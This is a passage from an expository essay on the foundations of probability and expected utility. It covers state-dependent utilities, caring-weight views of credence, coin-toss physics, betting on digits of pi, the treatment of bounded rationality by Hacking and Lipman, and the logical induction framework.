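| B | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Both calculations put C first, then A, then B. The same would be true for any list of bets, because

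0.5 × 9u(heads) + 0.5 × u(tails) = 5 × [0.9 × u(heads) + 0.1 × u(tails)],

and multiplying every expected utility by five doesn't change their order. We could even give heads a credence of 0.1 and multiply the heads utilities by 81.

In general, each state s contributes p(s) × u(A, s) to the expected utility of an action A. Take any other probabilities q that are above zero wherever p is, and define new utilities

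v(A, s) = p(s) × u(A, s) / q(s).

Then Σ q(s) × v(A, s) = Σ p(s) × u(A, s) for every action. If utility may depend on the state in this way, an agent's preferences fix only the product of probability and utility, and we can divide it between the two as we like. Adding a constant to the utilities in one state doesn't change the ranking of actions either, since every action gains the same amount. So Garrabrant can give the heads futures more weight without hoping for heads.

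Savage's theorem derives a single probability function from preferences, which seems to conflict with this, but the theorem also assumes that a given prize has the same utility in every state. Two of his axioms concern the issue directly. One requires that if an agent prefers one prize to another in some state, they prefer it in every state they consider possible. The other requires that the size of the prize makes no difference to which of two events an agent would rather bet on. Garrabrant's bettor obeys both axioms, whichever description we use. The assumption about utility rules out the second description, so that only the credences 0.9 and 0.1 fit the bets. Without it, comparing bets on the same prize, as Savage does, doesn't isolate belief, because the prize may matter more in one state than in another.

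The post *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex* describes this looseness as realistic and as an advantage of Jeffrey's decision theory over von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which takes the probabilities as given. But the algebra doesn't favor either reading, and it is the same whether or not the tails world exists.

### What a bet measures

David Matolcsi came to doubt probabilities by trying to define them through bets. In *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), he starts with the odds at which a person would take either side of a bet. These odds measure the person's probability of rain, but not of hyperinflation. Suppose someone prefers a dollar if there is no hyperinflation to ten dollars if there is. If a dollar were worth the same in both cases, this preference would imply a credence in hyperinflation below 1/11. But if hyperinflation makes money worth a tenth as much, the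 ten dollars are worth only as much as one dollar without it, and someone with a credence of 40% would make the same choice.

Matolcsi next uses the Sleeping Beauty problem to try prizes that keep their value, such as the experience of eating a piece of chocolate. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking a drug makes her forget it. At each waking, she can choose to get chocolate if the coin landed heads, or to get it if a random number generator succeeds, which happens with probability p. The value of p at which she is indifferent between the two is supposed to be her probability for heads.

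If two forgotten chocolates are twice as good as one, the first option is worth 0.5 and the second is worth 0.5p + 0.5 × 2p = 1.5p, so p is 1/3. But Beauty may think that repeating an identical experience adds nothing. The second option is then worth 0.5p + 0.5 × [1 − (1 − p)²], and p is about 0.382. Her "probability" for heads depends on how she values repeated experiences.

His last attempt uses a happy planet that appears far away, beyond the reach of anything on Earth. This works for the hyperinflation bet, but not for a bet on whether we live in a computer simulation, because it is unclear whether the planet would appear inside the simulation or outside it. It also fails for bets on the number of alien civilizations, since one more happy planet may matter less in a universe that already has many.

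Matolcsi concludes that probabilities are a useful shorthand for everyday questions, and that for stranger ones we should ask directly which action is better. Taking an umbrella helps the versions of him in rainy worlds and inconveniences those in dry ones, so he needs a way to weigh the two groups against each other, but the weights need not be probabilities.

The hyperinflation case doesn't support this conclusion as well as the others do. To see that the bet gives the wrong answer, we must already distinguish how likely hyperinflation is from what money would be worth if it happened. Matolcsi replies to a similar worry by explaining belief in terms of action. He says that anticipating an event means spending time thinking about its consequences, and being surprised means ending up in a situation one hadn't planned for. This covers much of what we use beliefs for, but people are also surprised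 by things they had no reason to plan for, such as how a long-dead king died.

### Whether anyone can be wrong

Matolcsi wants to be able to say that someone who gives a 50% probability to Bigfoot being in the next room is making a mistake. But if probabilities only express how much one cares about each possible world, this person may just care a great deal about worlds with Bigfoot in the next room.

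Garrabrant's answer borrows a distinction from the theory of value. People want some things for their own sake and others as a means, and they can be wrong about whether the means will work. Similarly, he calls a belief terminal if it expresses a person's basic weights, and instrumental if the person holds it because they think their basic weights imply it. Suppose someone believes that Garrabrant's biased coin is fair because they favor simple worlds, in which coins keep behaving as they have before. That preference can't be wrong, but the belief is wrong because their own principles don't support it. They have overlooked that Garrabrant chose this coin for a thought experiment.

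This allows for a lot of error. Most people who expect Bigfoot next door probably also expect the floor to hold them and the sun to rise, and it would be hard to find basic weights that support all three expectations. Garrabrant's reply does need some ordinary uncertainty, though. A person who hasn't worked out what their weights imply is unsure about logic, not about how much to care, and Garrabrant accepts that probabilities about logic keep their ordinary meaning.

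His reply also provides no argument against someone whose basic weights really do favor Bigfoot. Daniel Kokotajlo raised this problem in a discussion of Benya (2014), *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*. Suppose someone believes a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter. In a large enough universe, some copies of this person live in solar systems with such a teapot, and the believer can defend the belief by giving those copies the most weight. Kokotajlo asked whether Garrabrant's preference for simple worlds was different in principle. Garrabrant said that, objectively, it wasn't. He compared the preference to his view that killing is bad, which he holds without thinking that his opinion makes it bad.

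Kokotajlo then imagined two groups of physicists who measure simplicity differently and so expect different results from a huge particle collider. When the result comes in, the losing group can say that they evidently live in one of the more complicated worlds, and that they never predicted otherwise, but only cared less about this case. On the ordinary view, the result would count against them. This seems to be the most serious problem with the caring view, since experiments are supposed to settle such disagreements.

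### Learning as finding out what one can affect

The losing physicists would still change their behavior, because an agent with caring weights responds to evidence almost exactly as a Bayesian does. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.5 to worlds where a coin is fair and 0.5 to worlds where it lands heads nine times in ten. The coin lands heads. The worlds now divide as follows:

| | Heads | Tails |
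|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Biased coin | 0.45 | 0.05 |

A Bayesian rules out the tails column and rescales the rest, which gives the biased coin a credence of 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64. The caring agent rules nothing out, since the tails worlds exist and still matter. But a choice made after seeing heads usually has no effect in the tails worlds. They contribute the same amount to every option, so the agent can leave them out of the comparison. The remaining weights, 0.25 and 0.45, are in the same ratio as the Bayesian's credences, so they lead to the same choice.

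Bayesian updating and keeping one's original weights can recommend different choices when a choice affects worlds where the evidence was different. Suppose a reliable predictor asks for $100 if a fair coin lands tails, and pays $10,000 if it lands heads, but only to people who would have paid on tails. A Bayesian who sees tails and considers only what happens next will keep the $100. An agent who still cares about the heads world will pay, because being someone who pays on tails earns $10,000 there. Dai had already proposed a theory for such cases, updateless decision theory, in which an agent uses its original weights to choose a plan for every situation it might face. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai argues that ordinary expected utility with Bayesian updating is an approximation to this theory that works in most situations.

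Matolcsi applies the same idea to his own starting weights in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026). He gives worlds only about 0.1% of his concern for being mathematically simple. The rest goes to other kinds of worlds, including especially dramatic, beautiful or just ones. But the world he observes looks simple. All objects fall at the same rate, whereas a very dramatic world might have dragons that ignore gravity.

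Matolcsi could influence the dramatic worlds from here only if some strange story were true, such as a god in a dramatic world making simple-looking ones to find helpers. He allows 0.1% for such stories and then divides by four because they are contrived. The dramatic worlds therefore count for about 0.999 × 0.001 × 0.25, or 0.00025, against 0.001 for the simple ones, which makes them a fifth of his total influence. He lowers this share to about 1% after allowing for how little he knows about helping those worlds, among other things. He admits that he more or less made up these figures. The 0.1% also looks very much like an ordinary credence about what his actions would bring about, which suggests that he hasn't managed to do without probabilities.

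### Why simple worlds

In a multiverse that contains every possible world, some people just like us will see purple pumpkins start to fall from the sky. Benya uses this example to explain what Garrabrant's weights are for. A world with ordinary physics has a shorter description than one that also has a special rule about pumpkins. Someone who cares much more about simple worlds will therefore act as if the pumpkins won't fall.

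One commenter on Dai's post asked why anyone would choose these weights. The commenter argued that simple worlds are often unpleasant, and that if there is no fact about which world is real, it would be nicer to care only about worlds where everything goes well. Someone replied by asking whether the commenter, once convinced that all worlds are real, would put all their money into lottery tickets. If not, they already care about worlds where tickets usually lose. The commenter thought this was a good point, but still wanted to know what they would experience. Their past wishful thinking had failed, which they took as evidence about the world they were in. On the caring view, that failure shows only which worlds they can now affect.

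The lottery reply shows that most people's behavior fits weights that roughly favor simplicity, but not that they care about simplicity as much as the universal distribution requires. Under that distribution, each extra bit halves a world's weight, so a world that needs 100 extra bits to describe gets less than a billionth of a billionth of a billionth of the weight. Benya imagines everyone on Earth hearing a voice announce that all possible worlds exist equally. A world with one such event would need a longer description, but Benya's concern for its people doesn't shrink by anything close to that factor.

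Dai, commenting on Benya's post, also warned against treating simplicity weights as the right ones. The original case for the universal distribution was that, after enough evidence, its predictions approach those of the right distribution, whatever that is. That makes it a safe choice for prediction, but doesn't show that anyone should care about worlds in proportion to their simplicity. Matolcsi adds that people find simplicity appealing because they have already seen how well simple physics works. If so, they can't also treat simplicity as a starting point prior to all evidence.

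### Evils that will happen anyway

A more basic worry is that if every possible world exists, nothing we do makes any difference. The philosopher Robert Adams raised this worry in 1974, asking what could be "wrong with actualizing evils", given that they will happen in some other world if they don't happen in this one. If someone rescues a drowning child, a child just like this one will drown in another world.

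In *On the Plurality of Worlds*, Lewis replied that this argument is wrong about what we want. According to Cresswell, Lewis also considered a self-interested version, in which people needn't mind missing out on what they want because a counterpart, someone very like them in another world, will get it. Lewis answered that we care about whether we ourselves get it, not whether somebody or other does. Similarly, in the moral case, the rescuer wants this child to live and doesn't want to be someone who let a child drown. Lewis conceded that his view might cause trouble for a completely impartial ethics, in which it doesn't matter where good and evil occur, but he regarded such an ethics as an invention of philosophers.

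In *Possible Worlds* (2001), Pruss argues that Lewis's system leads to paradoxes about ethics, induction and probability.

Someone who adopts Dai's fourth reading can't fully use Lewis's reply, because they do care about what happens across all the worlds. They can say instead that some worlds count more than others, and that a decision affects more than one of them. Matolcsi, for example, counts the consequences of every decision that is logically correlated with his own, wherever it occurs. If the rescuer decides to jump in, so does everyone who reasons the same way from the same evidence, and the child lives in all the worlds where they succeed. In other worlds, someone who looks just like the rescuer walks past, but those worlds count for less if they need stranger rules to produce that result.

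However, the set of all possible worlds is the same whatever anybody decides. The rescuer can't add or remove a world, and what each world contains follows from its own rules. A defender who says the decision matters has to explain how it can matter when it changes neither the set nor anything in it.

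## Expected utility in a deterministic world

Branching universes and Lewis's possible worlds both give expected utility many real outcomes to average over. But people also use the formula when the facts have already settled on a single answer that they don't know. For example, they may not know how a coin that obeys Newton's laws will land, what the result of a long calculation will be, or what an unfamiliar digit of pi is.

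### How a predictable coin gives even chances

According to Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004), the statistician Persi Diaconis had Harvard engineers build a mechanical coin flipper and found that a coin launched in exactly the same way always landed the same way. When a person tosses a coin, its speed and spin at launch also determine how it lands, but people don't know these quantities and can't repeat them precisely.

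Mahadevan and Yong (2011), in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss*, explain an analysis that the mathematician Joseph Keller published in 1986. Keller considered a very thin coin that starts heads up, spins end over end and lands without bouncing. If its upward speed is u, it stays in the air for 2u/g seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At a spin of ω turns per second, it therefore makes

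N = 2uω/g

turns. It lands heads if N is within a quarter of a whole number, and tails otherwise.

Suppose the coin rises about 30 centimeters and is in the air for half a second. At 40 turns per second it makes 20 turns and lands heads, while at 41 it makes 20 and a half and lands tails. Heads and tails alternate in bands one turn per second wide, so spins from 39.5 to 40.5 give heads, those from 40.5 to 41.5 give tails, and so on.

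Now suppose a person's tosses average 40 turns per second and vary around that average in a bell curve. An average of 40 lies in the middle of a heads band, which favors heads as much as possible. Even so, the advantage soon disappears as the spin becomes more variable:

| Standard deviation of the spin (turns per second) | Probability of heads |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95.4% |
| 0.5 | 68.5% |
| 1 | 50.5% |
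| 2 | 50.0% |

In the last row, the probability differs from one half by less than a millionth of a percentage point. The exact shape of the curve makes little difference as long as it doesn't change much from one band to the next, because each heads band then gets nearly the same probability as the tails band beside it. Higher throws and faster spins also bring the probability closer to one half, because a higher throw makes the bands narrower and a faster spin usually varies by more turns per second.

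This way of deriving probabilities is called the method of arbitrary functions, because the starting distribution can have almost any smooth shape. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré introduced it in an 1896 textbook. His example was a roulette wheel with alternating red and black arcs. *Less is Different* (2011) explains that the probability of red approaches one half as the number of arcs increases, however the wheel spins and slows down.

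The method shows how a deterministic process can have probabilities other than 0 and 1, but it requires probabilities as input. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) objects that the method explains the probability of heads by assuming a probability distribution over launches, which itself needs justification. Philosophers still disagree about whether the method can make probabilities objective. *Quantum Probability via the Method of Arbitrary Functions* (2024) lists Michael Strevens and Carl Hoefer among those who think it can.

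This is less of a problem for someone deciding whether to bet, who can start from credences. Two people may have quite different opinions about how fast the coin will spin, but if each person's opinion is spread over many bands, both should still have a credence very close to 1/2 in heads.

### Knowing which side starts on top

Keller's coin only turns end over end, but real coins also wobble. Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery showed in 2007 that the wobble makes a coin slightly more likely to land with the same side up as it started. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains why by picturing an arrow that sticks straight out of the side that starts on top. During the flight, the arrow circles around a fixed axis and always makes the same angle ψ with it. The height of the arrow's tip is

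cos²ψ + sin²ψ × cos θ,

where θ is how far around the circle it has gone. The starting side is up whenever this number is positive.

For a perfect end-over-end toss, ψ is 90°, the first term is zero, and the arrow points up exactly half the time. At any other angle the first term is positive, which shifts the circle upward. For example, if ψ is 60°, the height is 0.25 + 0.75 × cos θ, and the starting side is up for about 60.8% of the cycle.

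In a vigorous toss, small differences in timing decide where in the cycle the hand catches the coin. The probability of the same side is then the fraction of the cycle for which that side is up:

p = 1/2 + (1/π) × arcsin(cot²ψ), for ψ between 45° and 135°.

This gives 50.2% for an angle of 85° and 51.0% for 80°. Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery used measurements of people's tosses to predict about 51%.

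Checking this requires distinguishing 51% from 50%, and Su estimates in *Are Coins Fair?* that doing so with any confidence takes about 250,000 tosses. An earlier set of 40,000 tosses by two people gave ambiguous results. For *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started* (2025), Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues collected 350,757 tosses, many of them at "marathons" of up to 12 hours. The 48 participants tossed coins of 44 kinds, caught them in the hand and filmed themselves.

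The coins landed on the side they started from 178,079 times, or 50.8%, with a 95% credible interval from 50.6% to 50.9%. They landed heads 50.0% of the time, so the bias is toward the starting side, not heads. In Bartoš and colleagues' table of individual results, the proportion of same-side landings ranges from 48.7% to 60.1%. The bias shrank as people tossed more coins, perhaps because practice reduced the wobble.

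So the right credence depends on what the bettor knows, even for the same toss in the same world. Someone who can't see which side starts on top should have a credence of 1/2 in heads. Someone who sees heads on top should have a credence of about 0.508, or perhaps near 0.6 if they know the tosser is the participant whose coins landed on the side they started on 1,682 times in 2,800. Someone who could measure the launch precisely should have a credence close to 0 or 1.

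An even bet of $100 on the starting side has an expected gain of 0.508 × $100 − 0.492 × $100 = $1.60. We can treat dollars as utilities because the sums are small. Only one result will happen, but a launch with a slightly different spin would have produced the other. Savage's states fit this case well because each state is a way the launch might have gone.

### A delivery route and a digit of pi

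A calculation has the same correct answer on every branch, even if many worlds is true. A believer in many worlds might suspect that a real coin, being made of atoms, lands heads on some branches and tails on others because of tiny quantum differences in the tosser's hand.

A delivery driver has a list of 20 addresses and a table of the distances between them. A customer offers the driver an extra $200 for finishing the round within 300 kilometers, with a penalty of $100 for failing. The driver has tried a few routes, and the shortest is 310 kilometers. There are about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ possible routes, too many to try by hand. On similar days, further searching has shortened the route enough about 40% of the time.

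The driver's credence in success is 0.4, so the offer has an expected value of 0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 100 = $20, and the driver should accept. Yet the driver has all the facts about the roads. The distances in the table determine whether a route of under 300 kilometers exists, so the answer could be different only if at least one distance were different.

A digit of pi doesn't depend on any physical fact, even distances. Suppose someone offers a ticket for $8 that pays $100 if the billionth decimal digit of pi is a 7. The bettor hasn't looked it up and knows nothing that favors one digit over another. Each digit from 0 to 9 makes up about a tenth of the digits of pi counted so far. If the bettor's credence in a 7 is 0.1, buying the ticket has an expected value of 0.1 × 92 − 0.9 × 8 = $2, so the bettor should buy it. At $12 the expected value would be −$2, and the bettor should refuse.

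The calculation has the same form for all three bets, though they differ in what would have had to change for the result to be different:

| Bet | Credence in winning | Gain or loss | Expected value | What a different result would have required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin lands as it started | 0.508 | +$100 or −$100 | $1.60 | A different launch |
| A route under 300 km exists | 0.4 | +$200 or −$100 | $20 | Different distances |
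| The billionth digit of pi is a 7 | 0.1 | +$92 or −$8 | $2 | Nothing could have changed it |

If the digit is a 3, it is a 3 on every branch of a quantum universe and in every one of Lewis's possible worlds, so no version of the bettor wins.

The ticket pays according to one digit of pi, so the other digits, though they all exist, are not its other outcomes. They do help explain the credence of 0.1, since a bettor who bought a ticket on each of the first billion digits would win about a tenth of the time. Von Neumann and Morgenstern likewise based their probabilities on long runs.

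### The agent who already knows the digit

Standard probability theory has trouble with the pi ticket. It gives probability 1 to anything that is true in every state, and a state is usually defined as a complete and consistent description of how things might be. The digits of pi follow from its definition, so if the billionth digit is a 3, it is a 3 in every state, and the only permissible credence that it is a 7 is 0. In Savage's theory, where an act assigns a consequence to each state, buying the ticket is then the same act as throwing away $8.

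An ideal agent in this theory is logically omniscient, meaning it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) calls this assumption unrealistic for bets on remote digits of pi and for planning problems too hard to compute, such as a larger version of the driver's problem.

Savage noted this problem himself in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). To comply fully with his theory, a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He wondered whether allowing for the cost of thinking could improve the theory. He was "inclined to believe" that this would lead to a paradox but "unable to demonstrate" it, in words that Lipman later quoted.

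The philosopher Ian Hacking answered in the same issue, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). He proposed replacing logical possibility with personal possibility. Roughly, something is possible for a person if they don't know it is false. Hacking also denied that people automatically know what follows from their knowledge. Someone can know one thing, and know that it implies another, without having drawn the conclusion.

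For the bettor, all ten digits are then possible, and a credence of 0.1 in each is acceptable. But not every set of credences is acceptable. Suppose the bettor would pay $12 for a ticket on each of the ten digits. Buying them all would cost $120 and pay back exactly $100. The bettor can see this without computing any of pi, since exactly one of the ten tickets must win. By contrast, someone who pays $8 for a ticket on 7 when the digit is 3 makes a bet that is certain to lose, but could discover this only by computing the digit or looking it up. Someone who bets on heads just after a coin has been tossed in a way that will make it land tails is in a similar position.

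Hacking's standard is easy to meet, perhaps too easy. By this standard, a person who has overlooked a one-line proof is as coherent as one who has overlooked a thousand-page proof. Later theories, such as logical induction, are stricter.

### States that could not obtain

Hacking changed the rules for credences, but he didn't derive them from preferences, as Savage had. The economist Barton Lipman derived them from preferences for agents who are not logically omniscient. His *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999) begins with a choice between $100 and a box. The box contains f(1) dollars, and a blackboard gives the definition of f: f(x) is 0 if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is x, and 200 otherwise. Lipman asks us to assume the digit is not 1, so the box contains $200.

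Standard theory predicts that a rational person will take the box, since the blackboard logically implies that it holds $200. An ordinary person has to treat the box as a gamble. If they have a credence of 0.1 that the digit is a 1, the box has an expected value of 0.1 × $0 + 0.9 × $200 = $180. Most people would probably still take it, but a very cautious person might prefer the $100. Standard theory can't represent that preference as caution, because the box isn't empty in any consistent state.

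Lipman traces the difficulty to the states the agent considers. Suppose the agent knows the axioms of mathematics and the rules of logic, so that they hold in every one of these states. If all the states are consistent, every theorem holds in them too, so the agent knows every theorem. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka had pointed out that one must therefore either accept this logical omniscience or include some inconsistent states, which he called "impossible possible worlds".

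One could add impossible states to Savage's list, but Lipman finds problems with this. Savage's agent must rank every act, meaning every possible assignment of prizes to states. If the agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits of the square root of 2, there would have to be at least 100,000 states, only one of them truly possible. There would be far more acts than states, and a person who can't work out one digit would have to compare them all. It is also unclear which impossible states to add. If the definition on the blackboard were f(x) = 200x, someone who failed to see that f(1) is 200 would need a state in which 200 times 1 is not 200.

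The third problem is that Savage's method relies on what the agent would prefer after learning various things. Lipman imagines someone choosing among three envelopes of money, and doubts that this person could have sensible preferences after learning that the first holds $10 more than the second, the second $10 more than the third, and the third $10 more than the first.

Lipman's solution is to start with consistent states and ordinary acts, and to derive the impossible states from the agent's preferences. He considers how the agent would choose after receiving each consistent set of information. Suppose the agent takes the box when told that it contains $200, but takes the $100 when given only the definition of f. The two pieces of information are logically equivalent, but the agent treats them differently, so Lipman adds a state in which the definition is true and the box is empty. Like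 the agent's utilities and credences, this impossible state is part of a description of the agent's preferences.

Lipman proves that, under fairly weak conditions, such an agent chooses as if maximising expected utility over the enlarged set of states. The conditions exclude some common limitations. For example, an agent with time for only one step of reasoning might be able to get from A to B, or from B to C, but not from A to C. The theorem doesn't cover this agent, because it applies only if the agent's view of which information implies which is transitive. The enlarged set of states is also not unique, so we can't infer from an agent's preferences exactly which impossibilities it has in mind.

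Lipman's sum can therefore include a state that exists on no branch and in no possible world, and the expected utility formula still works. The digit of pi is better evidence for this than the coin, because a believer in many universes can always say the coin landed the other way in one of them.

One way to resist is to say that the winning bettor could live in an impossible world. The philosopher Takashi Yagisawa has argued that if we accept Lewis's possible worlds, we should accept impossible ones too. Making sense of an $8 ticket this way would require believing in places where arithmetic is false. A more modest option is to say that expected utility properly applies only to outcomes that could occur, and that Lipman's extra states are just a technical device. Lipman does show that a similar device, with enough added states, lets expected utility represent even perfect reasoners who violate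 Savage's sure-thing principle. But this option still requires a theory of how to bet on pi, and it is hard to see what that theory would recommend other than multiplying credences by utilities and adding up the results.

### Computing the digit instead of betting

A rational person might still bet on the digit without computing it first because, as the British statistician I. J. Good pointed out, thinking takes time and effort. He distinguished between "type I" rationality, which maximises expected utility without accounting for that time and effort, and "type II" rationality, which accounts for them.

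Buying the $8 ticket without computing the digit has an expected value of $2. A bettor who computes the digit first will buy the ticket only if the digit is 7, so the expected value is 0.1 × $92 = $9.20. Computing first is therefore worth up to $7.20. Ordinary software can find the billionth digit of pi quickly and cheaply, so a bettor with a computer and no deadline should compute first. A bettor who has only ten seconds to answer, or who would have to compute the digit by hand, should buy the ticket without computing.

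This calculation uses the credence of 0.1. The bettor needs an opinion about how likely a 7 is to judge whether the computation is worth doing, so the advice to compute first doesn't make credences about mathematics unnecessary. Good accepted such credences and called them "evolving" or "dynamic" probabilities, because they can change through thought alone. For example, a chess player's estimate of the chance of winning from a given position changes during analysis.

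Good's answer leads to a regress, since working out the figure of $7.20 also takes thought, and so does deciding whether to work it out. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) considers the objection that it seems inconsistent to assume that people with limited reasoning choose the best way of deciding. Lipman's 1999 paper avoids the problem by treating the impossible states and their probabilities only as a representation of the agent's preferences, so it makes no sense to ask how the agent carries out the calculation. A behaviorist can accept this, but a mentalist, who thinks people really have credences and use them to decide, has to let the bettor stop deliberating at some point without having calculated that it is the best point to stop.

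## How a limited reasoner can assign probabilities to mathematical facts

Someone who stops calculating and bets on the billionth digit of pi needs a credence in each possible digit. Hacking's rules allow a credence of 0.1 in each of the ten digits, but they also allow 0.91 in 7 and 0.01 in each of the others, which also adds up to 1. If nothing favors one set over the other, credences about mathematics are little more than guesses.

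The philosopher Haim Gaifman made Hacking's idea more exact in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). He required an agent's credences to be coherent only over the statements the agent is considering. A bettor who considers both "the digit is a 7" and "the digit is odd" can see that 7 is odd, and so must give "odd" at least as much credence as "7". A formula for computing pi also determines the digit, but the bettor can ignore this until the statements they are considering include the steps of the computation.

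No computer program, however fast, can be coherent over all of arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines a 1982 framework by Gaifman and Snir that gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1. The paper shows that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities. If one could, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which the logician Alfred Tarski proved impossible. Since a formula of arithmetic can define anything a program can compute, no program can compute these probabilities either.

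A more modest aim is to give probability 1 to every provable statement and 0 to every refutable one. Mercier and colleagues find that formulas can define such probabilities, but programs still can't compute them. A program that computed them could sort provable statements from refutable ones by checking whether each probability was closer to 1 or to 0, and logicians have long known that no program can do this reliably. So a limited reasoner can be coherent over a small set of statements, as Gaifman proposed, or can approach coherence over all statements without ever reaching it.

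Neither option yet explains why 0.1 is a better credence in a 7 than 0.91.

### Sentences as shares

Scott Garrabrant, who did not apply his caring view to probabilities about logic, later helped to develop a theory of them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that revises its probabilities every day while a slow but reliable prover outputs a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. The program has to give sensible probabilities to sentences that the prover has not yet proved or disproved.

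To define "sensible", Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as a price. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 0.1 means anyone can buy or sell a share for 10 cents. The traders are also computer programs. Each day, a trader reads the prices so far and outputs a list of orders. Each trader must be efficient, meaning its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

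Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover publishes this theorem on day 20, the trader has never had more than $10 at risk. By day 1,020 it has spent $510 on shares worth $1,020, and its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day. Garrabrant and colleagues say such a trader exploits the market, because it can gain without limit while risking only a limited amount.

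Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents each and ten shares in another at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. The prover then proves that at least one of the two is true, but not which one. Together, the shares are now worth at least $10.

To count gains like this, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" that fits the theorems published so far and obeys the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not". *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if shares paid out only when the prover proved a sentence, their prices would measure whether the sentence was provable. Valuing shares this way lets unprovable sentences have probabilities too, and makes the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.

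The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader can exploit the market. A sequence of prices that meets it is a logical inductor. The criterion weakens the traditional requirement that nobody should be able to sell an agent a set of bets that is certain to lose. Under that requirement, a bookmaker who has computed a digit of pi can always take money from a bettor who hasn't, so only a logically omniscient bettor is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues instead limit what the bookmaker can compute.

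### Prices that no trader can beat

It isn't obvious that any program can meet the criterion. Suppose a sentence means "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling when the price reached 50 cents would profit at any price, because the sentence is true if the price is below 50 cents and false otherwise.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to change gradually as prices change. Suppose a trader's order for some sentence is 10 × (0.3 − p) shares, where p is the price in dollars. The trader buys one share at 20 cents, sells one at 40 cents and does nothing at 30 cents, so it makes no profit if the program sets the price at 30 cents. If a trader buys at every price, the program can set the price at $1, where a buyer can't gain, and if a trader sells at every price, the program can set the price at zero.

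With many sentences, changing one price can affect the orders for all the others, so the program needs a set of prices that works for all of them at once. A rule can adjust each price by adding the size of the trader's order for that sentence, while keeping the price between zero and $1. Because orders change gradually as prices change, a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this rule. At those prices, for each sentence, the trader either places no order, buys at $1 or sells at zero, none of which can earn it anything.

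The program only needs to approximate these prices. It tries one set of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. The limit is 50 cents on the first day and 25 cents on the second, so the trader gains less than $1 in total, however long it trades.

This deals with one trader, but there are infinitely many efficient traders. The program gives each a budget that limits its losses, and combines their orders into those of a single large trader. It adds traders each day, and keeps the stakes of later ones small enough to limit the total possible loss. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the large trader could too. The prices keep the large trader's gains below $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

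### What the prices learn

Many properties of good reasoning follow from this criterion, usually because a trader could profit if the prices lacked them. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must eventually settle. The settled prices form a coherent set of probabilities. They are 1 for provable sentences, 0 for refutable ones, and strictly between 0 and 1 for sentences the prover can never decide. No program can compute all the settled prices, but a logical inductor approaches them.

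The inductor can also learn patterns long before the prover confirms them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the prover can confirm this only by running it on one input at a time. On day n, the inductor assigns a probability to the claim that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. That probability approaches 1 as n grows, even if running the program on input n would take millions of years. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the rigorous mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

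Similarly, for any digit of pi, exactly one of the ten sentences "the digit is 0", "the digit is 1" and so on is true. If their prices add up to $1.20, a trader can sell one share in each and will have to pay out $1 on only one of them. As the digits get further along in pi, the sum of the ten prices must therefore approach $1, even while nobody knows what those digits are.

This still allows a price of 91 cents for a 7, but the track record rules it out. Garrabrant and colleagues choose digit positions with the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is far too long to write out in ordinary notation. On day n, the new sentence is "the nth of these digits is a 7."

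Assume that a tenth of these digits are 7s and that no efficient program can find a pattern in them. Take a trader that starts with $1 and, for each dollar it has, buys or sells a tenth of a share in a sentence. It waits for the prover to settle that sentence before trading in another. After 1,000 settled sentences, 100 of them true, it has the following amounts:

| Price of each new sentence | Trader's strategy | What $1 has become |
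|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | buy | $96 |
| 10 cents | buy | $0.65 |
| 10 cents | sell | $0.62 |
| 11 cents | sell | $1.69 |
| 15 cents | sell | $92 |

At 15 cents, for example, each of the 100 true sentences multiplies the trader's money by 0.915 and each of the 900 false ones multiplies it by 1.015. Any lasting error in the price would let some trader grow rich, though a smaller error would take longer to exploit. The price of each new sentence must therefore approach 10 cents. When the prover later reaches the sentence, its price moves to $0 or $1.

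The general theorem applies to any series of sentences that is pseudorandom with frequency p. Roughly, this means that a proportion p of the sentences are true, both in the whole series and in every infinite part of it that an efficient program could pick out in advance, even using the market's prices. The inductor's probability for the nth sentence on day n then approaches p as n grows.

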